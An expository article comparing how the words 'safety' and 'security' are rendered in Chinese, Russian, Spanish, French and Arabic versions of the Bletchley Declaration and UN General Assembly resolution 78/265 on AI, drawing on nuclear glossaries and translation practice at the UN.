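# How "safety" and "security" are translated in multilateral AI declarations and UN resolutions

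## Words for safety and security, and who translates multilateral texts

International texts on artificial intelligence (AI) rely on two English words, "safety" and "security". In technical English, safety means protection against accidents, malfunction and unintended harm, while security means protection against deliberate attack or misuse. In politics, security also means the security of states. One or both words appear in the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley Park in England (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024) and Paris (February 2025). One or both also appear in two resolutions that the United Nations (UN) General Assembly adopted in 2024. Resolution 78/265, of March 2024, has the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" in its title. Resolution 78/311, of July 2024, covers cooperation to build countries' capacity to develop and use AI.

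The General Assembly has six official languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. Three of them have one everyday word for both "safety" and "security". A Chinese text, for example, may use the same word, 安全 (anquan), for a promise of AI "safety" and for the security of the state. Governments could therefore agree on one text but read different commitments into it. How likely this is depends partly on each language's vocabulary and partly on who translates the text.

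### The distinction in English

A self-driving car can illustrate the difference between safety and security. If the car fails to brake for a pedestrian at dusk because its software learned mostly from daylight scenes, engineers would call this a safety failure, since nobody interfered with the car or meant any harm. If the car brakes well at dusk but an outsider breaks into its wireless connection and disables the brakes, that is a security failure. The pedestrian suffers the same injury either way, but the first failure calls for more varied training data and more testing in poor light, while the second calls for better protection of the connection.

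The computer scientists Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish the two terms by intent. They define AI safety as a system's capacity to avoid "unintended harmful outcomes", and AI security as its resilience "against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations". They use an example from computer networks to show that the two also require different methods. A checksum, a short number that anyone can calculate from a message, lets the receiver detect whether noise on the line has garbled it. It doesn't protect against an attacker who rewrites the message on purpose, because the attacker can calculate a new checksum. The sender then needs a code that depends on a secret key.

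Either kind of failure can also lead to the other. As Lin and colleagues point out, a hijacked car is a security breach that ends in a safety failure, and attackers can exploit a predictable flaw in a system. A system can also fail on only one count, as when a medical program protects its records well but gives biased diagnoses.

English speakers apply these definitions loosely. Lin and colleagues wrote their paper because researchers and officials use the terms inconsistently, and sometimes interchangeably. Their main example is the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which includes malicious use among the risks AI safety must address. So a translator who finds "AI safety" in an English text cannot assume that the drafters meant to exclude attackers.

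The distinction is more settled in the nuclear industry, and translators have already had to put it into all six UN languages. *The Language of Nuclear Security* (Homan, Rane and colleagues, 2023) summarises how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses the two terms. Nuclear security concerns criminal or unauthorised acts, such as theft and sabotage, while nuclear safety concerns accidents, such as a fire or a flood, and the resulting radiation risks. The IAEA's own glossary notes that there is no exact distinction between the terms in general usage.

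### The vocabulary of the other official languages

The table lists the main words, with literal translations where they help. The last column gives the nuclear terms for safety and security, in that order.

| Language | Everyday nouns | Adjectives a translator can pair | Nuclear terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 安全 (anquan) for both | 安全 (anquan), "safe, secure"; 可靠 (kekao), "reliable" | 核安全; 核安保 |
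| Russian | безопасность (bezopasnost) for both | безопасный, "safe, secure"; защищённый, "protected" | ядерная безопасность; физическая ядерная безопасность |
| Spanish | seguridad for both | seguro, "safe, secure"; protegido, "protected" | seguridad tecnológica; seguridad física |
| French | sûreté; sécurité | sûr, "safe, sure"; sécurisé, "made secure" | sûreté nucléaire; sécurité nucléaire |
| Arabic | salāma or amān; amn | maʾmūn, "safe, reliable"; muʾamman, "secured" | al-amān al-nawawī; al-amn al-nawawī |

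**Chinese.** Anquan covers both safety and security. Levisen and Ye's *The Cultural Pragmatics of Danger* (2024), a collection of linguistic studies, includes compounds of anquan that mean seat belt, safety exit, food safety, state security and the UN Security Council. A translator who needs a second noun can use 安保 (anbao), which suggests guarding and protection. China has accepted this solution for nuclear matters. The P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2022) uses 核安全 (he anquan) for nuclear safety and 核安保 (he anbao) for nuclear security. China coordinated the first phase of work on the glossary, in which the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) set out common terms in four languages.

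The same glossary translates "positive security assurances", which are promises to help a state that suffers or faces a nuclear attack, as 积极安全保证, again using anquan. The glossary therefore uses anquan for both the safety of reactors and the security of states, and anbao for protection against thieves and saboteurs. Chinese readers have to tell from context which meaning of anquan applies. The adjectives "safe" and "secure" have no such ready pair in Chinese, since anbao does not naturally describe a computer system. A translator can repeat anquan, leave one adjective out, or use a related word such as 可靠, "reliable", which keeps the two terms distinct but changes the meaning of "secure".

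The Russian noun безопасность joins bez, "without", to a word for danger, so it literally means "absence of danger", whatever the source. *Security in Slavic* (Makarova, Nesset and Janda, 2025) examined the Slavic translations of the first hundred examples each of "security" and "safety" in a large collection of parallel texts. Words with the root of безопасность accounted for 95 of the Russian translations of "security" and 89 of those of "safety". The samples are small, and a reviewer objected that translations may not reflect how people speak, but translations are the right kind of evidence for how translators use these words.

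Russian nuclear experts add an adjective to distinguish security from safety. The P5 Working Group lists nuclear security as физическая ядерная безопасность, literally "physical nuclear safety/security", and nuclear safety as plain ядерная безопасность. Another possible word for security is защищённость, "protectedness", with its adjective защищённый. Makarova and colleagues found it among the twenty words closest in use to безопасность in a large internet corpus. It suits the technical sense of security quite well because it implies something to be protected from.

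In Spanish, seguridad covers both safety and security, and the adjective seguro can also mean "certain". Spanish IAEA documents add a qualifier to distinguish the two: seguridad tecnológica for safety and seguridad física for security. Outside the nuclear field, translators can use protegido ("protected") for "secure", much like защищённый in Russian.

The nuclear qualifiers are hard to carry over to AI. "Physical" security describes fences and guards around a reactor better than it describes stopping a thief from copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, over a network. "Technological" safety would hardly distinguish anything in a text entirely about technology. A translator who wants to preserve the English distinction in a Russian or Spanish version of an AI resolution will probably choose a different adjective rather than add a qualifier.

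**French.** In nuclear work, *sûreté* means safety and *sécurité* means security. The IAEA's safety glossary is titled *Glossaire de sûreté* (2007), and the agency's French publications use "normes de sûreté" for safety standards and "orientations sur la sécurité" for security guidance. Aviation reverses the two words, using *sécurité* for preventing accidents and *sûreté* for preventing hijackings and bombs. French readers from aviation and nuclear power could therefore attach opposite technical meanings to the same noun in an AI text. The adjectives cause less trouble. *Sécurisé*, a participle meaning "made secure", is familiar from secure websites and payments, which leaves *sûr* for "safe". But *sûr* also means "sure" or "reliable", which brings it close to "trustworthy".

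**Arabic.** The nouns salāma and amn come from different roots. Salāma suggests soundness and freedom from harm, and amn appears in the Arabic names of the Security Council and many state security agencies. Arabic also has amān, from the same root as amn, which the IAEA uses for "safety". When Homan and colleagues searched the internet for information on nuclear safety and security in Jordan, they ran two searches in English and one for each local term. This took more than four searches because "safety" had several Arabic translations.

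The adjectives maʾmūn and muʾamman are closer in meaning than the nouns salāma and amn. Both come from the root of amn, but maʾmūn describes something that can be relied on to be safe, while muʾamman describes something that somebody has secured. Ordinary Arabic print also omits most vowel signs and the mark for a doubled consonant, so muʾamman looks the same as muʾmin, "believer", and readers have to rely on context.

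### A semantic study of security and anquan

Saying that anquan "covers both" English words is useful shorthand, but it takes the English distinction as the standard and treats the Chinese word as two English words combined. The linguists Goddard, Junker and Ye (2024) tried to avoid this in *Security, Sicherheit, ānquán*, a chapter of the volume on danger. They compared English "security" first with "safety" and then with its nearest counterparts in German and Chinese.

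Goddard and colleagues use the natural semantic metalanguage, which explains words by paraphrase. The analyst may use only a small stock of simple words, such as "someone", "something", "good", "bad", "do", "happen", "want" and "know", which linguists in this school believe every language can express. A few slightly more complex concepts, such as "country", are also allowed. The restriction is meant to prevent circular definitions. A dictionary that explains "secure" as "safe" and "safe" as "free from danger" is little help to a Chinese reader. In simple words, one might roughly describe a safe place as "bad things don't happen to people in this place", and a secure one as "if someone wants to do something bad in this place, this someone can't do it". These are only illustrations; the paraphrases in the chapter are more elaborate. Goddard and colleagues checked their analysis against large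 collections of text, including two corpora of Chinese.

For English, they separate "safety" from "security" and then distinguish a group of meanings of "security" that involve countries. They therefore define the political sense separately, rather than treating it as just ordinary security on a larger scale. For Chinese, they distinguish two senses of anquan before discussing its use in international relations and public security. They conclude that these words differ more across languages than many people would expect, and that the differences are related to culture.

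The translator's problem is therefore somewhat worse than a shortage of words. Even where a text pairs "security" with anquan without objection, English and Chinese readers may understand the terms slightly differently. However, the study examined the general meaning of the nouns and did not test how officials read a particular clause. Drafters can also narrow a word by convention, as the five nuclear powers did when they set anquan beside anbao. The finding gives a reason to look for different readings of an AI text, but it cannot show that any government has adopted one.

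### Is English almost alone in having two words?

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), the American advocacy group Center for AI Policy's commentary on the change, called English "one of the few languages" that separate the two ideas, and contrasted it with Chinese. The contrast has some basis, since a Chinese translator who uses *anquan* for both words would give the institute the same name before and after the change. Homan and colleagues agree that in many languages the two terms are one word or speakers treat them as interchangeable. In their Indian case study, the searches for both terms used the same Hindi word.

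The claim is still wrong as a generalization. French and Arabic, both UN languages, are enough to refute it. Bulgarian is another counterexample, although some other Slavic languages differ from it. In the samples that Makarova and colleagues collected, Bulgarian translators used words with the root sigur- for 80 of the hundred examples of "security", and words with the same root as Russian безопасность for 90 of the hundred examples of "safety". Ukrainian, Croatian and Slovene translators did not distinguish between the two English words.

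Even when a language has two words for safety and security, its speakers may not agree on which is which. Turkish has güvenlik, which can mean either in daily speech, and emniyet, which people mostly associate with the police. Homan and colleagues report that the Turkish Atomic Energy Authority used güvenlik for safety and emniyet for security, while the foreign and defence ministries did the reverse. The ministries were more concerned with security and used the more common word for it. Two Turkish officials discussing the same English document could use both words carefully and still misunderstand each other more than if they had only one word.

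Many languages have two words for safety and security, or can easily make a second, but relatively few divide the meanings between them as technical English does. In some languages the division depends on the industry, as it does in French for nuclear reactors and aircraft. A government can keep AI safety and AI security apart in any of the official languages, but its translators have to choose to do so and readers have to recognise the distinction.

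### How UN resolutions get their language versions

At the UN, those translators belong to the Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff. Rule 47 of the General Assembly's rules of procedure requires the Secretariat to translate the Assembly's documents and resolutions. Rule 51 gives the six languages equal standing as official and working languages, and rule 56 requires the documents and resolutions to be published in all six.

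The negotiations are much less multilingual. According to UNITAR's *Guidelines for United Nations Resolutions* (2020), the UN training institute's handbook for diplomats, a delegation may submit a draft in any official language, but most submit in English and a few in French or Spanish. Sponsors who begin in another language may need an English translation before they can negotiate or look for supporters, so an English version often exists before the Secretariat officially receives the text.

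Once the sponsors have agreed on a text, one of them submits it to the Secretariat with a signed paper copy. The official who accepts it asks whom the editors or translators should contact with questions. The Secretariat needs at least four business days to process the draft and issue it in all official languages, and the rules require that members have it no later than the day before they consider it. UN drafts state the language in which they were originally written. A typical example is the UN Committee on Conferences' *Pattern of conferences* (2017), a draft resolution that recalls the Assembly's demand for equal treatment of the official languages and is marked "Original: English".

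This sequence affects which words a translator can choose. By the time the draft arrives, delegations may have spent weeks on the English wording. The translator has a few days to find a good equivalent for an awkward adjective, and cannot drop it without departing from the agreed text, even if the target language already covers its meaning. If the meaning of "secure" is unclear, the contact person can explain what the sponsors intended, but is unlikely to negotiate the Russian or Arabic equivalent with other delegations. The non-English versions of a resolution therefore usually reflect the judgement of professional translators more than a bargain between governments.

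Translators can consult the UN's multilingual terminology database and glossaries published by the specialised agencies. The main purpose of the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety and Security Glossary* (2022) is to make usage consistent. Member states also monitor translation quality. In the UN Committee on Conferences' *Draft report* (2014), delegations asked about the use of contractors and insisted that quality was paramount.

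Discrepancies still get through. Rule 15 of the Assembly's rules of procedure allows late additions to the agenda if they are important and urgent. The French version once said "importance ou d'urgence", so a French reader could think that either importance or urgency was enough. In December 1967 the Assembly took note of a correction from "ou" to "et". Four years later it approved a request for the Secretary-General to compare the rules in all official languages, and editors made further changes as a result. The nuclear powers' glossary, written by experts who met for years, also has a slip. The English, French and Russian versions of its foreword mention 60 new terms, while the Chinese version mentions 60 entries in total. It is hard to see what any government could gain from that. A difference between versions should not be treated as a sign of policy without further evidence.

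### Summit declarations

An AI summit has no permanent secretariat and no rule about languages. The host government negotiates the declaration with the other participants, publishes it, and may commission translations for the participants or its own public. A participating government can make another translation for its ministries and newspapers, or leave its citizens to read the English. Nobody is responsible for comparing the translations, and two Chinese versions of the same declaration may use different words for "safe" without either being wrong.

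Who produced a translation therefore affects what one can infer from it. When a Secretariat translator renders two English adjectives with Chinese words of similar meaning, the choice is little evidence of what the Chinese government, or any other, intends. A ministry's own translation of a summit declaration is better evidence of how its government reads the text, since ministry staff chose the words and their superiors allowed them to be published. That evidence is still weak where the language has only one everyday word for both "safety" and "security", because a translator in a hurry would often choose the same word as one making a political calculation.

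## The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023

On 1 November 2023, the first day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the European Union agreed a short declaration on the risks of advanced AI. The countries included China, the United States, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), but not Russia. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) is a political statement with no legal force. The British government's website labels it a policy paper. It has no signatures and ends with a list of the "countries represented", though governments and newspapers usually say that the countries "signed" it, as the Australian Government did. The governments "affirm", "recognise", "encourage" and "resolve", but they set up no body to check on one another, and the only date they mention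 is 2024, for a further meeting.

The governments' firmest promises concern cooperation. They resolved to support an international network of research on "frontier AI safety". Frontier AI here mainly means general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones of the day. They also planned to identify "AI safety risks" of shared concern and to write their own policies in response, while accepting that their approaches could differ with national circumstances and laws. A government could rely on that clause to do less than its neighbours, however the declaration was translated.

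### The English wording

The words "safe", "safety", "secure" and "security" appear seventeen times in the body of the declaration, counting "cybersecurity".

| Word | Uses | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| safe | 3 | how people should design and use AI; the "safe development" of AI; AI "that is safe" |
| safety | 12 | a quality to ensure or consider (4); "safety risks" (2); safety testing (2); research on "frontier AI safety" (2); an item in a list of concerns (1); the name of future summits (1) |
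| secure | 0 | |
| security | 2 | "food security"; "cybersecurity" |

The governments mentioned food security as a field where AI might help and cybersecurity as one where powerful models might do harm. Neither use of "security" is about protecting an AI system. The governments did not mention model theft or tampering with training data, which fall under Lin and colleagues' definition of AI security.

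The Bletchley Declaration affirms in its opening paragraph that AI should be "safe, in such a way as to be human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". This wording includes "safe" and "trustworthy" but not "secure", the third adjective that the General Assembly would use four months later. President Biden had already used all three two days before the summit, in an executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. The British government's press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (UK Government, 2023), summarises a video address in which King Charles spoke of keeping the technology "safe and secure". The drafters may have left out "secure" because the summit was about safety. A delegation may also have objected, but nothing in the text points to that.

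"Safety" in the declaration, however, covers more than protection against accidents. The paragraph that introduces "safety risks" also attributes substantial risks to "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Misuse is a security matter in the strict technical sense, but the declaration treats it as a safety risk. A later paragraph on developers' responsibility for safety also ends with the need to prevent misuse. Canada's minister for innovation used the word in the same way when leading a summit discussion on "risks to safety from frontier AI misuse", according to the Government of Canada's *Canada helps shape global dialogue on the responsible and safe use* (2023).

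In the declaration, the English word "safety" is close in scope to the Chinese 安全 (anquan), which covers both safety and security. Translating one as the other therefore loses less meaning here than in a text that pairs "safe" with "secure".

### Translations and their status

Only the English text appears to have official standing. None of the participating governments seems to have published a full translation into Chinese, French, Russian, Arabic or Spanish, even as a courtesy. The available material in these languages consists of news releases, press reports and at least one private translation.

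Canada's federal government publishes in English and French, but it does not appear to have issued a French text of the declaration. The French version of its news release, *Le Canada contribue à façonner le dialogue mondial* (2023), links to the declaration twice and marks both links "(anglais)". It would probably have linked to a French text if one had been available. The French government does not appear to have published one either, although France took part in the summit and agreed to host a later one.

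**Chinese.** Huanqiu, the website of the state-run newspaper *Global Times*, carried an article from the Shanghai news site The Paper under the title *首个全球性AI声明* ("The first global AI statement"), which quoted several sentences of the declaration in Chinese. A week or so later, the *Global Times* reporters Cui and Chen (2023) translated other passages in *首届AI峰会落幕,《布莱奇利宣言》能否防止“智能叛变”?* ("First AI summit ends: can the Bletchley Declaration prevent an 'AI mutiny'?"). The first article spells Bletchley 布莱切利 and the second spells it 布莱奇利, which suggests that the journalists had no official Chinese text to copy from.

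*布莱切利宣言 The Bletchley Declaration 2023年11月1日 学习ing* (Cong0ks, 2024), a post on a programmers' blog, sets a complete Chinese version beside the English as a study exercise. The Chinese reads like machine translation. For example, "classifications and categorisations" becomes 分类和分类, "classifications and classifications". The version shows how the declaration's vocabulary comes out in ordinary Chinese, but it has no official status and is poor evidence of how any government reads the text.

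Spain and Chile both took part in the summit. The Spanish trade site ESMARTCITY (2023) reported a declaration for the "desarrollo seguro y responsable" (literally "safe/secure and responsible development") of AI. That pair of adjectives comes from the title of the British press release. The declaration itself has "human-centric" and "trustworthy" between "safe" and "responsible". In French, L'Économiste Maghrébin (2023), a Tunisian business magazine, quoted a Canadian newspaper's sentence about AI developed "de manière sûre et responsable", which closely follows another line of the press release. Many readers outside the English-speaking world will have read a translation of the British press release rather than of the declaration.

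**Arabic.** Saudi Arabia and the UAE were the two Arabic-speaking participants. Neither government appears to have issued an Arabic text, so there is no official choice among the Arabic words for "safety" to examine. Newspapers in both countries covered the event in English, including Arab News (*Saudi Arabia is one of 28 countries to sign Bletchley Declaration*, 2023) and The National (*Bletchley Declaration targets 'harms' in a new age of AI*, 2023).

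**Russian.** Russia was not a party to the declaration, and no other government seems to have produced a Russian text, so any Russian translation in circulation is unofficial. The Moscow news agency Interfax covered the declaration as news about Ukraine. Its English report, *Ukraine signs Bletchley Declaration on safe use of AI*, relied on Ukrainian media and the British government's website.

Governments sometimes translate summit texts and label the result. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a Japanese version of the next summit's declaration, *安全、革新的で包摂的なＡＩのためのソウル宣言* (2024), under the heading 仮訳 ("provisional translation"), so readers know who produced it and how far they can rely on it. The Bletchley Declaration has no comparably labelled translation in the five UN languages other than English.

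### How translators rendered the key phrases

The table compares the main English phrases with the wording used by journalists, the Canadian government and Cong0ks. The French phrases come from Canada's news release, except for *sûr*, which comes from the press. The news release summarises the declaration, so its phrases only partly match the English ones.

| English | Chinese | French | Spanish |
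|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit | 人工智能安全峰会, "AI anquan summit" | Sommet sur la sécurité dans le domaine de l'intelligence artificielle | Cumbre sobre Seguridad de la Inteligencia Artificial |
| safe | 安全 | sécuritaire; sûr | seguro |
| safety risks | 安全风险, "anquan risks" | risques pour la sécurité, "risks to safety/security" | |
| frontier AI safety | 前沿人工智能安全, "frontier AI anquan" | | |
| intentional misuse | 故意滥用, "deliberate misuse"; 有意识滥用, "conscious misuse" | utilisation abusive, "misuse" | |
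| unintended issues of control | 意外控制问题, "accidental control problems"; 无意识控制, "unconscious control" | | |

In Cong0ks's version, all seventeen uses of the English words become 安全 (anquan). Two have the suffix 性 (xing), which makes the word name a property, much like "-ness" in English. In most cases the neighbouring word makes the meaning clear. 粮食安全, "grain anquan", can only mean food security, and 网络安全, "network anquan", is the normal term for cybersecurity. But 前沿人工智能安全, the phrase for "frontier AI safety", leaves open whether the research network should study accidents, attacks or both, though the English is not much more precise.

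The difference between "safe" and "secure" does disappear in Chinese when one compares documents. In the same month as the summit, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and partner agencies from other countries issued guidelines for "secure" AI system development, a text about security in the technical sense. The official Chinese version, NCSC's *安全AI系统开发指南* (2024), translates "secure" as 安全 (anquan), the same adjective The Paper used for the "safe" AI of the Bletchley Declaration. A Chinese reader therefore has to look at the contents to learn that one document is about safety and the other about security, which an English reader can tell from the adjectives. The publishers of the guidelines included agencies from Britain, the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Nigeria but none from China, so the use of 安全 for "secure" was not Beijing's choice.

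Canada's French release similarly uses *sécurité* for both "safety" and "security" in one sentence. According to the English release, leaders stressed the need to "safety-test" models against risks including those to "national security", a phrase that does not occur in the declaration. The French release has "tester la sécurité des modèles d'IA" for the first and "la sécurité nationale" for the second, so the adjective *nationale* marks a distinction that English makes with different nouns.

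The adjectives in that release are less consistent. The title uses "utilisation sécuritaire et responsable" for "responsible and safe use". *Sécuritaire* is a normal word for "safe" in Canadian French, but in France it more often relates to policing and law and order. The release later gives the title of Biden's executive order with "sûrs, sécurisés et fiables" for "safe, secure, and trustworthy". The same government thus switched from *sécuritaire* to *sûr* when the translator had to distinguish "safe" from "secure". French can make this distinction, but the wording of the Bletchley Declaration did not require it.

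### Accidents and deliberate harm

The declaration separates accidental from deliberate harm with words other than "safety". It contrasts "intentional misuse" with "unintended issues of control", and then mentions catastrophic harm that could be "either deliberate or unintentional". These words are easy to translate. Cong0ks uses 故意 (guyi), "deliberate", for both "intentional" and "deliberate", and 意外 (yiwai), "accidental", or 无意 (wuyi), "unintentional", for their opposites. A Chinese reader can still tell that the paragraph covers two kinds of risk, even though both fall under the heading of 安全 risks.

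The *Global Times* article keeps the contrast but mistranslates one half of it. Cui and Chen translated the passage as a warning about 有意识滥用, "conscious misuse", and 无意识控制, "unconscious control". The English phrase means that people might fail to control a system, or that the system might not do what they intended. "Unconscious control" is unclear, and they asked Yao Jia, a law professor at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, to explain it. Yao gave malicious code and deceptive emails as examples of conscious misuse. Yao's example of unconscious control was hallucination, where a model trained on flawed data produces new falsehoods that people believe.

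Cui and Chen's report preserved the contrast between deliberate and accidental harm for Chinese readers, but it turned the worry about losing control of a powerful system into a worry about unreliable answers, which is a much smaller problem. The change came from the phrase "unintended issues of control", which is awkward even in English, and not from the word 安全.

Cong0ks, a blogger with no apparent diplomatic motive, makes a worse slip. In the English, the governments' agenda includes greater transparency "by private actors developing frontier AI capabilities". The Chinese sentence puts a comma after "transparency", which makes the development of frontier AI capabilities a separate agenda item, alongside metrics and tools for safety testing. Anyone who relied on this translation could conclude that 28 countries had promised to build more powerful AI.

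The opening sentence changed more subtly in translation. In English, AI should be safe "in such a way as to be" human-centric, trustworthy and responsible, so the last three qualities describe the kind of safety the governments want. The Paper's translation, as Huanqiu carried it, lists 安全、以人为中心、值得信赖和负责任 ("safe/secure, human-centred, trustworthy and responsible") as four separate qualities. The Chinese reads better than the original, and few people would act differently because of the change.

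### British and Chinese accounts of the agreement

The British government presented the declaration as a diplomatic success. Its press release opens with the agreement of 28 countries, "including the US, EU and China", on the risks of frontier AI and the need for international action. It repeats the passages on misuse, loss of control and catastrophic harm, then covers the British AI Safety Institute and future summits. "Safety" is the main term throughout, and "safe and secure" occurs only in the King's remarks.

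The Chinese government emphasised its own proposals. *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023), an English report by the state news agency Xinhua, describes a speech by Wu Zhaohui, vice minister of science and technology, and the delegation's promotion of the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping had announced two weeks earlier. The delegation called for developing countries to have more say in AI governance, and for equal emphasis on "development and security". The report does not mention the declaration. It is dated 1 November and may have been written too early to include it, but an article by China's ambassador in *The Times* of London ten days later does not mention it either. Chinese newspapers reported the declaration openly, and The Paper's headline named China among the signatories.

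Other accounts show more common ground on substance. *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023), from the Hong Kong public broadcaster RTHK, reports that China promised to work with Western governments to manage the risks. *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that attended the summit, adds that Wu called for AI to stay under human control. It also quotes the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, who was pleased that China had "ended up signing the same communique that everyone else did".

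The Chinese accounts also show how Chinese institutions translate 安全 when they choose the English word themselves. Xinhua used "safety" for AI and "security" for the world order, so its staff evidently distinguished the two senses. In the Chinese report that The Paper quoted, Wu's delegation offered to discuss 人工智能安全治理, which Xinhua translated as "AI safety governance". The same passage mentions China's 全球安全倡议, which Xinhua translated as the "Global Security Initiative".

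The ambassador's article, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *Chinese Ambassador to the UK Zheng Zeguang Publishes an Article* (2023), sorts the Chinese initiative under three headings. The second, "Security of AI", covers risk testing, privacy and data security, and fairness towards ethnic and religious groups, most of which British officials would have called safety or ethics. English speakers would expect to find the fight against terrorists who misuse AI under security, but it is in the section on development. So within two weeks Xinhua had written "AI safety" and the embassy "security of AI" for much the same field. Xinhua may have followed the name of the summit, and the embassy may have used the usual English translation of a Chinese policy heading.

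China's AI governance initiative uses 安全 (anquan) in the senses of both "security" and "safety" within a few lines. In the Chinese text, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议*, one paragraph calls on countries to uphold a shared 安全观 (anquan guan, "anquan outlook"). The official English text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), translates this as a vision of "security". The next paragraph calls for improvements in the 安全性 of AI technology, along with its reliability, controllability and fairness, so the word there describes a product. The initiative lists controllability separately from 安全性, whereas the Bletchley Declaration treats loss of control as one of the safety risks.

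Because 安全 means both "safety" and "security", a writer can easily move from one sense to the other. Cui and Chen first quote the declaration on "AI 安全 risks" and describe national policies that would strengthen 安全 and "promote development", though the English sentence they were summarising does not include that second aim. They then cite Yao Jia on China's principle of giving equal weight to development and 安全, which official English versions translate as "development and security". A Chinese reader could easily take the declaration as support for an established domestic policy. An English reader would at least see the wording change from "safety" to "security".

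Ukraine, as well as China, connected the declaration with security. The Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Ukraine signed international declaration on AI safety* (2023) quotes deputy minister Georgiy Dubynskiy on how AI can both strengthen systems' defences and make cyberattacks more successful. Ukrainian, like Russian, normally uses one word for "safety" and "security", which may explain the connection. But the declaration itself names cybersecurity among the especially worrying fields, so Dubynskiy could have reached the same point from the English text alone.

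## "Safe, secure and trustworthy" in the six versions of resolution 78/265

The Bletchley Declaration does not describe AI as "secure". Four months later the UN General Assembly used the word in the title of its first resolution on AI, resolution 78/265, which concerns the use of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems for sustainable development. The three adjectives occur together more than twenty times in the resolution, so the translators needed equivalents they could repeat. The French, Russian and Arabic versions use three adjectives that roughly match the English. The Chinese version also has three, but with "reliable" in place of "secure", and the Spanish version has only two.

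### Origin of the phrase

*The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), a note from the American Society of International Law, traces the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" to the executive order on AI that President Biden issued on 30 October 2023. Biden required developers of powerful AI systems to share safety test results with the US government, and directed federal agencies to set standards and create tests to ensure that AI systems were safe, secure and trustworthy. He also wanted the United States to "lead efforts to establish a strong international framework" for AI, and the American delegation worked on the resolution as a result of that instruction.

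The order's title refers to the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use" of AI (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*). The adjectives describe what people do with AI, whereas in the UN title they describe the systems themselves. The UN wording was a little easier to translate, since words such as "protected" and "secured" fit a thing better than an activity.

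The phrase had other sources besides the order. In July 2023 the heads of seven American AI companies had made voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and trust. The Group of Seven (G7) industrial democracies used the same language in their Hiroshima process, a set of talks on advanced AI. Their leaders welcomed its guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers on the day Biden issued the order. The United States belongs to the G7, so it is hard to say whether the order's wording came from the G7 texts or the reverse. The General Assembly used the phrase again in July 2024. The Trump administration has since rescinded the order, but the phrase remains in resolution 78/265.

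In everyday English, "safe and secure" is also a stock phrase, like "peace and quiet". A reader who knows only the UN text could take the two words as separate technical requirements or as a single idea. A translator who takes them as a single idea does not need a second adjective.

### Adoption without a vote

The English draft, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), is dated 11 March and lists 55 countries as sponsors. By its adoption on 21 March, the resolution had 123 sponsors, according to the UN General Assembly's Official Records. China joined between those dates. Russia did not become a sponsor, but no member asked for a vote.

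Mishra (2024), in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, a report for the UN's news service, also put the number of countries backing the American text at more than 120. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the US ambassador, said that all 193 members had "spoken in one voice". Adoption without a vote is a weaker sign of agreement than that, since a government that dislikes part of a text can stay silent. Staying silent also had few consequences in this case because, as *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* points out, the Assembly set goals and principles but created no rules and did not begin work on a binding treaty.

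The UN's meeting summary, *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*, covers the ambassador's speech introducing the text. She warned that AI-generated content could damage political debate in a year of many elections, praised AI's use in diagnosing disease and predicting floods, and wanted to prevent governments and others from using AI to undermine peace and human rights. The summary does not mention attacks on AI systems, although "secure" in technical English means protected against such attacks.

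The translators had about a week to do their work. The UN General Assembly's French draft, *Saisir les possibilités offertes par des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle* (2024), and its Chinese draft both carry the dates 15 and 18 March beside their job numbers, and both give English as the original language. Their titles already use the same adjectives as the adopted versions. The Chinese draft does not list China as a sponsor, so the Chinese wording existed before China sponsored the resolution. Chinese diplomats may still have commented on the translation informally, but nothing in the documents suggests that they did.

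### The title in six languages

The table shows how the title describes the AI systems in each official language. The gloss "safe/secure" marks a word that covers both English terms.

| Language | Wording in the title | Literal gloss |
|---|---|---|
| English | safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems | |
| Chinese | 安全、可靠和值得信赖的人工智能系统 | safe/secure, reliable and worthy-of-trust AI systems |
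| French | systèmes d'intelligence artificielle sûrs, sécurisés et dignes de confiance | safe, secured and worthy-of-trust AI systems |
| Russian | безопасных, защищенных и надежных систем искусственного интеллекта | safe/secure, protected and reliable AI systems |
| Arabic | نظم الذكاء الاصطناعي المأمونة والمؤمَّنة والموثوقة | safe, secured and trusted AI systems |
| Spanish | sistemas seguros y fiables de inteligencia artificial | safe/secure and reliable AI systems |

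The Arabic spelling is a reconstruction because text copied from the UN General Assembly's Arabic file has scrambled letters. The substitutions are regular enough to reverse.

### Protection against attack

Suppose a hospital uses an AI program to read X-rays. The program performs well for years, until an outsider tampers with the data the hospital uses to update it. In technical English, the program was reliable, and perhaps safe, but not secure. It is clearer in some languages than in others whether the Assembly's phrase covers this case.

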